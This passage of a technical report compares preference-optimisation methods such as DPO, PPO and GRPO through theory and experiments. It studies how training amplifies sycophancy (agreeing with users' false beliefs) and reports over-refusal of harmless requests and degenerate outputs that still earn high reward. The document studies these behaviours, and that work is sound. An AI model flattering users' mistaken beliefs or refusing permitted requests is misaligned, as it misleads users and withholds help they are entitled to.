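### Where the pairs come from

DPO is known as an offline method because of how people usually run it. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the responses in the pairs came from the SFT model, and suggested that developers who use someone else's dataset first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so that it better matches the dataset. Song (2026) explains in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that, when the two don't match, the policy trains on responses that it would hardly ever write. One remedy is to give more weight to pairs that are likely under the current policy. Another is to generate new pairs during training, which takes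 more computation.

Bhaskar and colleagues sampled DPO's pairs from the policy itself and used the same reward model as for PPO and GRPO. The optimisers can then learn from the same kind of response and the same scores, and they differ mainly in the coefficient they assign to each response. For two responses that score 0.9 and 0.2, RLOO's coefficients are +0.7 and −0.7. GRPO's are +1 and −1, as they would be for any two unequal scores. DPO uses the scores only to determine which response is better. Its coefficients start at $+\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$ and shrink as the policy learns to separate the two responses.

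## What theory predicts about the choice of optimiser

PPO, RLOO and DPO share the KL-penalised objective and would all produce the same policy if they reached its maximum. The choice among them would then affect the resources needed for training but not the assistant. Theorists have worked out what this ideal case implies for behaviour and several ways real training departs from it.

### The best policy for a given reward

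With the factor $Z(x)$ that makes its probabilities add up to 1, the best policy for a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

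When this expression replaces $r$ in the objective for that prompt, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and any other policy scores lower on the objective by β times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

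Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with the user or correct them. The reference model agrees with probability 0.4 and corrects with probability 0.6. The reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. At β = 1, the best policy agrees with probability $0.4e/(0.4e + 0.6)$, or 0.64. The table gives this probability for other values of β, and for a reference model that agrees only 1% of the time.

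| β | Agreement under the best policy, starting from 0.40 | Starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.996 |

### Why PPO and DPO should reach the same policy

DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry model with the expression in $\pi^*$. $Z(x)$ cancels, and DPO then searches for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. RLHF first searches for the *reward* that makes those choices most probable, then uses PPO to search for the best policy under that reward.

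Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO's change of variable from rewards to policies does not restrict the preferences it can represent. If two rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and the same best policy. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, each such family of rewards has exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

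In the example, suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the agreeing answer one point higher than the correcting one, and at β = 1 a perfect PPO run raises the agreeing answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.64. DPO's loss on the same choices is lowest at a margin of 1. The policy reaches that margin when the agreeing answer has a log-ratio of 0.48 and the correcting one −0.52, again giving probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36.

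Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the optimisation is exact, and the network can represent the solution. This holds for any number of comparisons, because both methods fit the same data by the same criterion. Under these conditions, the reward, the data and β alone determine the assistant's behaviour. The result does not extend to GRPO in its original form, because dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the balance between reward and KL penalty from prompt to prompt.

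### Predicting a change in behaviour

The reference model, the reward and β should be enough to predict how training changes a given behaviour if the result does not depend on the optimiser. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes such a prediction for agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys. Its β is the inverse of the one used in this report, so a larger β in the paper means stronger optimisation. The formulas below are converted to this report's β.

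Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the best policy, the average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z(x)$, where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the reference model's responses. Since $Z(x)$ is itself the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, subtracting the reference model's rate of agreement gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

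Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. In the example, the covariance at β = 1 is 0.412 and $Z(x)$ is 1.687, so agreement rises by 0.244, from 0.40 to 0.64. The same formula works for any bounded measure of a response, such as whether it refuses or hedges.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the change also equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z(x)$. Here $p$ is the reference model's probability of agreeing, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor $p(1-p)$ that a model confident of the facts has almost no agreement to amplify. This holds under weak optimisation but can fail under strong optimisation. In the last column of the table, a model that starts at 1% agreement ends at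 99.6% when β is 0.1.

When β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r)/\beta$. The condition for more agreement is then that agreeing responses earn a higher *average* reward than correcting ones. One can check this mean-gap condition by scoring a sample of responses.

The mean-gap condition can fail under stronger optimisation, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare responses with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while nine in ten correcting responses earn 0 and the rest, which are unusually good explanations, earn 5. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the condition predicts more agreement. At β = 10, agreement does rise, from 0.40 to 0.41. At β = 1, where optimisation is stronger, it falls to 0.10, because the best policy has moved most of its probability to the excellent corrections.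 Two optimisers compared at different strengths could therefore appear to have opposite effects on sycophancy, even with the same reward and reference model.

A similar result holds for best-of-N, in which the developer draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let $U$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no two responses tie, the change in behaviour is

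$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of responses, not on the size of the gaps between their rewards. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one in the example, best-of-2 picks an agreeing one 64% of the time and best-of-4 87%. The best-of-N formula describes what the procedure actually does, unlike the formula for $\pi^*$, because best-of-N involves no training that could stop short of the optimum.

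### From labellers' choices to the reward

In these formulas, optimisation only amplifies a preference that the reward already contains, which Shapira and colleagues trace to the labellers. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can make the rewards for the two kinds of response differ. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labellers perfectly and the data are unlimited, the gap between the average rewards equals the average log-odds with which labellers choose the agreeing response. In the example, a 73% chance of choosing the agreeing response gives log-odds of 1, and therefore a reward gap of 1.

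Because the measure averages log-odds, counting wins can mislead. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correcting response 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins once in a thousand comparisons. Labellers then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.33, so the learned reward is lower for agreement on average. If Bradley-Terry fits the labellers only roughly, the sign of the average log-odds is reliable only when their magnitude exceeds a bound that depends on the fitting error.

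This bias favours whatever view the user expresses, so a dataset can contain it on both sides of a political question, and balancing the dataset by topic would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers may like a supportive tone even when they don't share the user's belief, or that they may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes are an important cause, training should produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when users of a chat product rate its replies.

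They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example, λ is 1 at every β, and agreement returns to 0.40, so the reference model's own sycophancy remains. The policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among the agreeing responses or among the correcting ones, so it preserves whatever else the policy learned from the reward about clarity or tone.

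Computing a separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, but a single λ for all prompts can hold average agreement at the reference level. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement score from the reward, which reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. Doing so would require detecting when a response endorses a false belief. People often imply their beliefs rather than state them, so any detector will make errors that the policy may learn to exploit.

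### How often the reward favours agreement

Their experiments measure how often real reward models meet the condition for amplification. The prompts come from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's belief or objection to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, the team generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

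The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher for prompts that challenged a first answer. These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, so the general claim that human feedback rewards flattery is wrong for them.

The team then divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N with a separate model, an SFT version of Llama 3. As N grew, the chosen responses agreed more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. This result supports the theory, but the test is not very demanding because the team used the same reward model to measure the gap and to pick the responses. It mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's.

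A PPO-trained version of the same Llama model also agreed with users more often than the SFT version. This result fits the theory less well, because if the reward favours correction on most prompts, overall agreement rises only if it increases more on the remaining prompts than it falls on those.

Style may also explain part of the measured gap. The instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive text, and the team did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also odd. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves nothing to correct.

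### Near-certain preferences and missing responses

Many preference datasets record one choice per pair. Suppose labellers would choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, but only one labeller sees the pair and picks that answer. In the data, the agreeing answer then wins 100% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can match a certain win only with an infinite gap in reward, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows. In the limit, the policy gives the rejected answer zero probability whatever the value of β, so β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

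Azar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose loss sets a fixed target for the margin. Training a reward model on the same pairs also pushes the gaps between its scores towards infinity. But if the developer stops that training early, the scores stay finite, and PPO then maximises a finite reward minus the KL penalty.

Responses that are missing from the data cause a different failure. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.495 each and a third answer, C, 0.01. The dataset compares only A and B, and A wins 73% of the time. At β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when A is 2.7 times as probable as B. This is true of a policy with A at 0.73 and B at 0.27, but also of one with A at 0.073, B at 0.027 and C at 0.9. Both have the same loss, although the second usually gives an answer that no labeller has judged. With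 the same β, a perfect PPO run would reach the second policy only if the reward model scored C at about 7.4, with A at 1 and B at 0.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a theorem about *coverage*, which measures how well the data represent the responses a policy might give. To guarantee that DPO finds a good policy, one needs global coverage: a constant $C$ such that, for every possible policy,

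$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

For text, this constant is enormous. If each token of a 100-token response has a 10% chance under the reference model, the whole response has a probability of $10^{-100}$, and $C$ must be at least $10^{100}$. For RLHF, the bound has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. PPO can keep the policy in that region because it measures the divergence on responses freshly sampled from the policy. DPO's loss uses only the responses in the dataset, so the policy it produces can have infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

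Xu and colleagues, who also found that PPO outperformed DPO in experiments, had earlier constructed a case in which DPO chooses a response that RLHF would never give. Their construction assumed certain preferences and arbitrarily large errors in reward learning. Song and colleagues prove their result without either assumption, but they acknowledge that the bound RLHF needs can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence, so RLHF's guarantee may be weak in practice.

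Their analysis gives a more favourable account of likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses and the network has learned what separates better from worse, lowering both can shift probability to a good response that the dataset lacks. If it hasn't, the probability may shift to something worse. To limit this risk, they add a KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh samples that need no labels. This hybrid beat plain DPO on summarisation and on general chat benchmarks.

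### Why a separate reward model might help

Coverage explains why DPO can go wrong, but Swamy and colleagues doubt that it accounts for all of reinforcement learning's advantage. They point out that a reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond the comparisons used to train it, and that no human judges the new responses the policy writes. Using a reward model can therefore lose information but not add any, yet in most published comparisons it gives better results than DPO.

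To isolate the cause, they used DPO's loss in every run. They trained small open language models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. In the offline runs, they applied DPO directly to the human comparisons. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and they applied DPO to the best and the worst. All other settings were the same. With GPT-4o as judge, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether training used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without new human data.

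Several explanations fit these results poorly. Both kinds of run used the same penalty for leaving the reference model, so a difference in regularisation cannot explain the gap. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate, although it should have helped further if extra samples simply made the optimisation easier. The team also considered whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, but online training still improved the offline DPO model when the human comparisons were replaced with a narrow set drawn from a single model.

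They did find that an ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a DPO-trained policy used as a reward model, even when both started from the same network and the same data. They explain this by arguing that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, recognising a good path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough for learning to judge but not for learning to write. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

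The equivalence theorem doesn't rule this out. Every policy corresponds to a reward and every reward to a policy, but converting a reward into a policy is much harder than the reverse. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities have to reflect how well the text could still turn out after each token, much like the forecasts of PPO's critic. Reinforcement learning has to derive those forecasts from a reward on finished text, while DPO has to learn them directly from the comparisons.

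If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the task was to write two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's words follow those of a human-written reference, and online training gave no improvement. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowledge of the reference summary, and a model with that knowledge could write the reference out.

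The coverage theory could also explain the two-word result. A dataset covers a far larger share of the possible two-word summaries than of the possible paragraphs, so the theory predicts a smaller gap for two-word summaries. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage. All of this evidence comes from summarisation with small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to refute their hypothesis.

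Their experiment suggests that the benefit comes from combining a separate reward model with fresh samples, since DPO's loss gained equally from that combination. PPO, RLOO and online DPO should therefore all share the benefit, which is limited to finding responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned a simple rule such as "agreement is good", a method that follows the reward model more closely will also follow that rule more closely.

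Fresh samples do not always help, either. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either an existing dataset or the model's own responses, and had the same preference model judge the pairs in both cases. The figures are changes, in percentage points, in the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark:

| Model | Existing dataset | Model's own responses |
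|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

After one round of training on the existing dataset, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from training on its own responses but only 3.0 from a second round on the dataset. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits from high-quality ones, which it can by then write itself. An optimiser's apparent advantage can therefore depend on how good the starting model is.

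### What the proofs leave out

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would end if it ran to completion. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy would multiply the odds of a response by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, for each extra point of reward. A real training run is very unlikely to get that far. Early evidence comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier. Both would have earned the same reward at their optimum, so at least PPO had stopped short of it.

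We can infer little about a policy's behaviour from how far it falls short of the optimum. In the example with two answers and β = 1, the best policy scores 0.52 on the objective. The reference model, which agrees with the user 40% of the time, and a policy that agrees 86% of the time both score 0.40. Two optimisers could therefore reach equal values of the objective and produce assistants with very different habits, and we could not tell from the theorems about $\pi^*$ which optimiser produces which.

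The proofs also assume that the policy for each prompt can be set independently. In a neural network, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that makes the model more agreeable about muscle and fat may also change how it answers a question about tax. The proofs don't determine the policy on prompts outside the training set, where most users' questions fall. Two optimisers could produce the same policy on every training prompt but different answers to those questions.

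## Experiments that compare optimisers on the same data

Researchers cannot work out from theory whether different optimisers produce assistants that behave differently in real training runs, so they have tried to find out by experiment. The obvious design is to train copies of one starting model on the same set of preferences with different optimisers, then compare the results. The effect of the optimiser is hard to isolate because switching from PPO to DPO usually changes the loss, the responses the model learns from and the source of the reward all at once. Each optimiser also has its own settings, and a poor choice can make any optimiser look worse than it is.

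### PPO against DPO in 2024

Two papers from 2024 framed the debate over PPO and DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al.) concluded that PPO did better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al.) tried to separate the effect of the algorithm from those of the preference data and the reward model. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi et al., 2025) reports that this line of work found PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks, and that larger reward models and synthetic data labelled for helpfulness also improved results.

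In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post, one of Ivison's co-authors writes that the choice between popular preference datasets normally matters more than the choice of algorithm. He had also heard privately, many times, that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, but he complains that people who make such claims don't say which benchmarks the average covers.

In 2024, Tang and colleagues studied the gap between online and offline methods. Sun and colleagues cite them for the view that DPO can do badly on unfamiliar inputs because the policy never generates its own responses during training.

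### Seventeen algorithms with the same tuning budget

People who propose a new method have little reason to spend weeks tuning the old one they compare it with. Spangher and colleagues tried to correct for this by running the same hyperparameter search for every algorithm. The search covered three learning rates, three weights on the KL penalty and three values of one further setting, which they chose after consulting the people who developed each algorithm. The project took more than 3,500 training runs.

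Every run started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters that already had fine-tuning for the task. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the other came from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. A reward model of the same size scored the responses. A Gemma model with 7 billion parameters then compared the best version from each algorithm with the starting model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates:

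| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with fresh samples | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues list five consistent top performers: IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of several samples. However, IPO did well only on summaries, and in dialogue it barely beat the starting model.

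With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the ranking of the leading methods is unreliable. The team also estimates that the judge is right only about 70% of the time. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50% and hide real differences, while a bias the judge shares with the reward model could exaggerate them.

PPO's deficit of about 10 points is harder to put down to chance, but an equal search budget doesn't guarantee equally good tuning. The third PPO setting in the search was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. The search left out the clip, the number of steps per batch and λ, which sets how far PPO relies on its critic. Ahmadian and colleagues had already found that λ clearly affected reward. The result is good evidence that PPO does poorly after a small search, which matters to a developer with limited time. It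 is much weaker evidence about how PPO performs at a company that has tuned it for years.

Unlike a win rate, the paper's sample outputs show what a user would see, and some are alarming. Asked to summarise a post about a relationship, one model wrote the fragment "increa" dozens of times. Another summary consisted only of the letter A. Spangher and colleagues warn that a model can collapse in this way and still receive high rewards, so they ask readers to look at the win rates as well as the reward curves.

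### Refusals, length and accuracy

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured several kinds of behaviour separately. They took LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, after SFT on general instructions and trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on about 20,000 examples, roughly half from general instructions and half from a safety dataset. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer, one criterion at a time. On a sample of 1,920 answers, its verdicts matched human annotators' 98.4% of the time for safety and 84.8% for proactivity, the team's term for offering a safe alternative or guidance when refusing.

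The table gives results at a sampling temperature of 1. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are sets of harmful requests not used in training, and AlpacaEval is a set of ordinary requests. The last three rows show the share of answers that the judge rated at least as good as the reference, and the proactivity figure is adjusted for unsafe answers.

| Measure | SFT | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
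| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 58.1% | 17.9% | 11.0% | 28.6% | 41.6% |
| Unsafe answers, DataAdvisor | 91.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 34.3% | 45.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, AlpacaEval | 1.4% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Proactivity, DataAdvisor | 0.5% | 32.8% | 74.7% | 23.5% | 19.2% |
| Conciseness, AlpacaEval | 48.7% | 56.1% | 25.6% | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| Factuality, AlpacaEval | 60.5% | 58.9% | 66.2% | 66.9% | 62.1% |

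A user would notice many of these differences. The PPO model gives shorter answers and refuses about one in twenty harmless requests. The DPO model gives longer answers, and when it refuses a request, it usually suggests an alternative. Janiak and colleagues link these suggestions to the model's tendency to write at length. The KTO and ORPO models comply with many harmful requests that the other two refuse.

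The safety figures are also relevant to prompts outside the training set, which the theory does not cover. Models trained with the four optimisers gave similar results on held-out prompts from the safety dataset used in training, where all of them gave unsafe answers less than 9% of the time. Their results differed much more on DataAdvisor, where the rates ranged from 2% to 46%.

We can't be sure that the loss functions caused this difference, because the team did not match the strength of training across optimisers. For PPO, they tuned the KL penalty to keep the divergence from the reference model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply at larger divergences. They report no such tuning for the other optimisers. DPO ran at a β of 0.1 and KTO at 0.5, and the larger β probably kept the KTO model closer to its unsafe starting point. A KTO run with a smaller β might have refused as often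 as the DPO model. Settling the question would require measuring each optimiser at several distances from the reference model, as studies of over-optimisation do.

The team also tried best-of-N, using PPO's reward model to choose among 16 answers from the SFT model. The chosen answers were still unsafe on 73.9% of the DataAdvisor prompts, compared with 2.0% after PPO training. Best-of-N can only select from the SFT model's answers, and few of its answers to these prompts were refusals.

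Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO "excel in factual accuracy", but this is less well supported than the conclusion about refusals. They define factuality as accuracy and completeness together, and the two methods with the highest scores also write the longest answers. On a summarisation test, they instead used a classifier trained to detect claims that the source does not support, and the four methods scored between 80.5% and 81.2%. The longer answers may well have scored higher because they were more complete, without being less prone to error.

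### What the judge makes of length

AI judges tend to favour long answers, and correcting for this can change a study's conclusion. Sun and colleagues report both the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a version adjusted for length. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on an existing dataset, its answers became 17% shorter. The raw win rate fell from 24.5% to 22.9%, while the adjusted rate rose from 24.6% to 27.7%.

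The same experiments show that DPO does not always lengthen answers. The Llama model's answers became shorter after training on the dataset and about 5% longer after training on its own responses. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave answers 2.3 times as long as before after training on the dataset and 1.6 times as long after training on its own responses. All four runs used the same loss function, so the preference pairs and the starting model must account for the difference.

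Reward data can have a similar effect on PPO. Janiak and colleagues point out that, unlike their own PPO model, an earlier one that other researchers had trained on general instructions without the safety data tended strongly towards long answers. Ahmadian and colleagues also found longer answers after DPO than after PPO, but neither study supports a general rule that DPO makes an assistant wordier than PPO does.

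### Rankings that change with model size

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of a deployed assistant. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested whether a ranking found at one size holds at another. He built a single program for all the methods, so that differences in code could not affect the outcome, and trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts, and SFT used the worked solutions. GRPO sampled four answers per question and had no KL penalty. These are percentages of test problems solved:

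| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO scores lowest of the trained models in the table at the three smaller sizes and highest at 7 billion parameters. SFT is the best offline method at 1.5 and 3 billion and the worst at 7 billion. If rankings can reverse between 3 and 7 billion parameters, a ranking from small models is a poor guide to choosing a method for a model many times larger.

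Much of the reversal, however, comes from the format of the answers. The test counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote it in the expected form. That explains the dip at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% under lenient scoring, which accepts an answer in any form. At 7 billion, Li reports that lenient scoring lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9, which leaves both at about 80 or 81% and nearly closes a gap of 9.4 points. This suggests that the two models are about equally good at school mathematics.

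Tuning may explain SimPO's failure on the smaller models. SimPO multiplies β by the average log-probability per token, and Li set β to 0.1 with a target margin of 0.5. To reach that target, the chosen answer's tokens must be about 150 times as probable, on a geometric average, as the rejected answer's. DPO sums over tokens, so with the same β and answers of 100 tokens, it reaches a margin of 0.5 once the two log-ratios differ by 0.05 per token. The same β therefore has a very different effect in each method. SimPO got the best score at 7 billion parameters with these settings, so they can work, but the experiment doesn't show how SimPO would do on small models with settings chosen for it.

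Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of the DPO loss, five times each. None beat ordinary DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse. He compares this to earlier work on image generators, where many published improvements disappeared in controlled tests. The comparison is apt, but five runs per method could reveal only large effects. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, and even that difference was not significant after Li corrected for making 19 comparisons. For 12 of the methods, a bug in how the program ordered the data made all five runs end with exactly the same training loss, so it is unclear how independent the runs were.

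From these results, Li ranks the effects by size: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online against offline learning, and 1 for the loss function. The last figure seems too low for his own results. KTO and SimPO differ by 5.6 points at 7 billion parameters, and DPO leads SimPO by more than 10 points at 1.5 billion. A safer conclusion is that most of the 20 losses performed too similarly for this experiment to separate them.

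Outside GSM8K, the choice of method made little difference to scores. At 1.5 billion parameters, the trained models were within 0.54 points of one another on the harder MATH problems, and within 0.47 points on average across three tests of general reasoning. No method moved the general average more than 0.3 points from its starting value. This is reassuring about side effects on ability, but training was short and confined to mathematics. The study also did not measure tone, refusals or flattery, which could differ between two chat assistants with the same scores on all these tests.

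### Where imitation is enough

SFT probably did well on Li's smaller models partly because it learned from correct worked solutions, while the preference methods learned from the model's own attempts. SFT competes well with preference methods when good examples exist. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about a language error in which an assistant receives a food order in Spanish and chooses the right tool, but fills in the order in English, so the order fails.

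A team at Amazon trained models to make tool calls in response to Spanish requests, then tested them in Spanish and three other languages. They gave PPO and GRPO the same rewards, including credit for using the user's language. SFT on correct examples removed a large share of the errors and matched or sometimes beat reinforcement learning. GRPO's advantages were small and appeared mostly with unfamiliar tools and in preserving general reasoning. However, unlike many questions to a chat assistant, a tool call has a correct answer that developers can write down.

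### Fresh samples or a different loss

An experiment that separates the effect of PPO's and GRPO's loss functions from the effect of their fresh samples must change one and keep the other fixed. Swamy and colleagues and Sun and colleagues kept DPO's loss and varied the use of fresh samples. They found that fresh samples can help a great deal, but that the benefit depends on the starting model.

The opposite test keeps the fresh samples and changes the loss. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO this way, collecting new preferences during training, and it tied with REINFORCE with a baseline on both tasks. GRPO was also level with them, within the margins of error. Bhaskar and colleagues likewise ran DPO, PPO and GRPO on fresh samples, with Llama models of 8 billion parameters and Qwen models of 7 billion. They mainly wanted to know whether a model gives better chat answers if it first writes out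 its reasoning. It did with every optimiser, which makes the finding more credible, and GRPO gave the best results overall.

Li's figure of 9 points for online learning is the difference between GRPO and DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. These methods differ in their loss as well as in where their responses come from, so the figure does not isolate the effect of fresh samples. SFT, which is also offline, came within 3.6 points of GRPO and took about a sixth of the time. The details of an online loss can matter too. GSPO, which uses one probability ratio for a whole response, scored 39.6%, compared with 58.0% for GRPO, and CISPO fell to 5.2%. The GSPO and CISPO scores come from the end of the first of three passes through the data, and the CISPO run had broken down numerically, so they are better evidence of how easily a run can fail than of the best each method can do.

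The source of the responses has usually affected win rates more than the loss has, provided that the training run worked at all. The safety results of Janiak and colleagues don't fit this pattern. DPO, KTO and ORPO all learned offline from the same data, yet their rates of unsafe answers on DataAdvisor were 2.4%, 34.3% and 45.8%. DPO did as well as PPO on this test, even without fresh samples. None of the three offline methods used fresh samples, so the differences among them must come from the losses or their settings. Findings about win rates may therefore not apply to refusals of dangerous requests.

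### How much the reward model and prompts matter

Experiments that keep the optimiser fixed and vary other parts of the training help show how large the differences between optimisers are by comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned by SFT to reason before answering, and trained it with GRPO under different conditions. The chat score is an average over three benchmarks, and the knowledge score comes from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

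| Reward model | Prompts | Chat score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before GRPO) | none | 11.5 | 61.1 |
| Skywork, first version | requests from real chats | 35.4 | 61.7 |
| Skywork, second version | requests from real chats | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| ArmoRM | requests from real chats | 14.8 | 54.6 |
| Skywork, first version | UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 50.7 |
| Skywork, first version | random sample of a general training set | 25.5 | 59.5 |

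Replacing the first Skywork model with ArmoRM, another widely used reward model, removed most of the gain in chat. Changing the prompts lowered the score by up to 10 points. The team attributes the lower score to a shortage of ordinary conversation in the random sample, where many prompts were mathematics problems or attempts to trick the model into unsafe answers.

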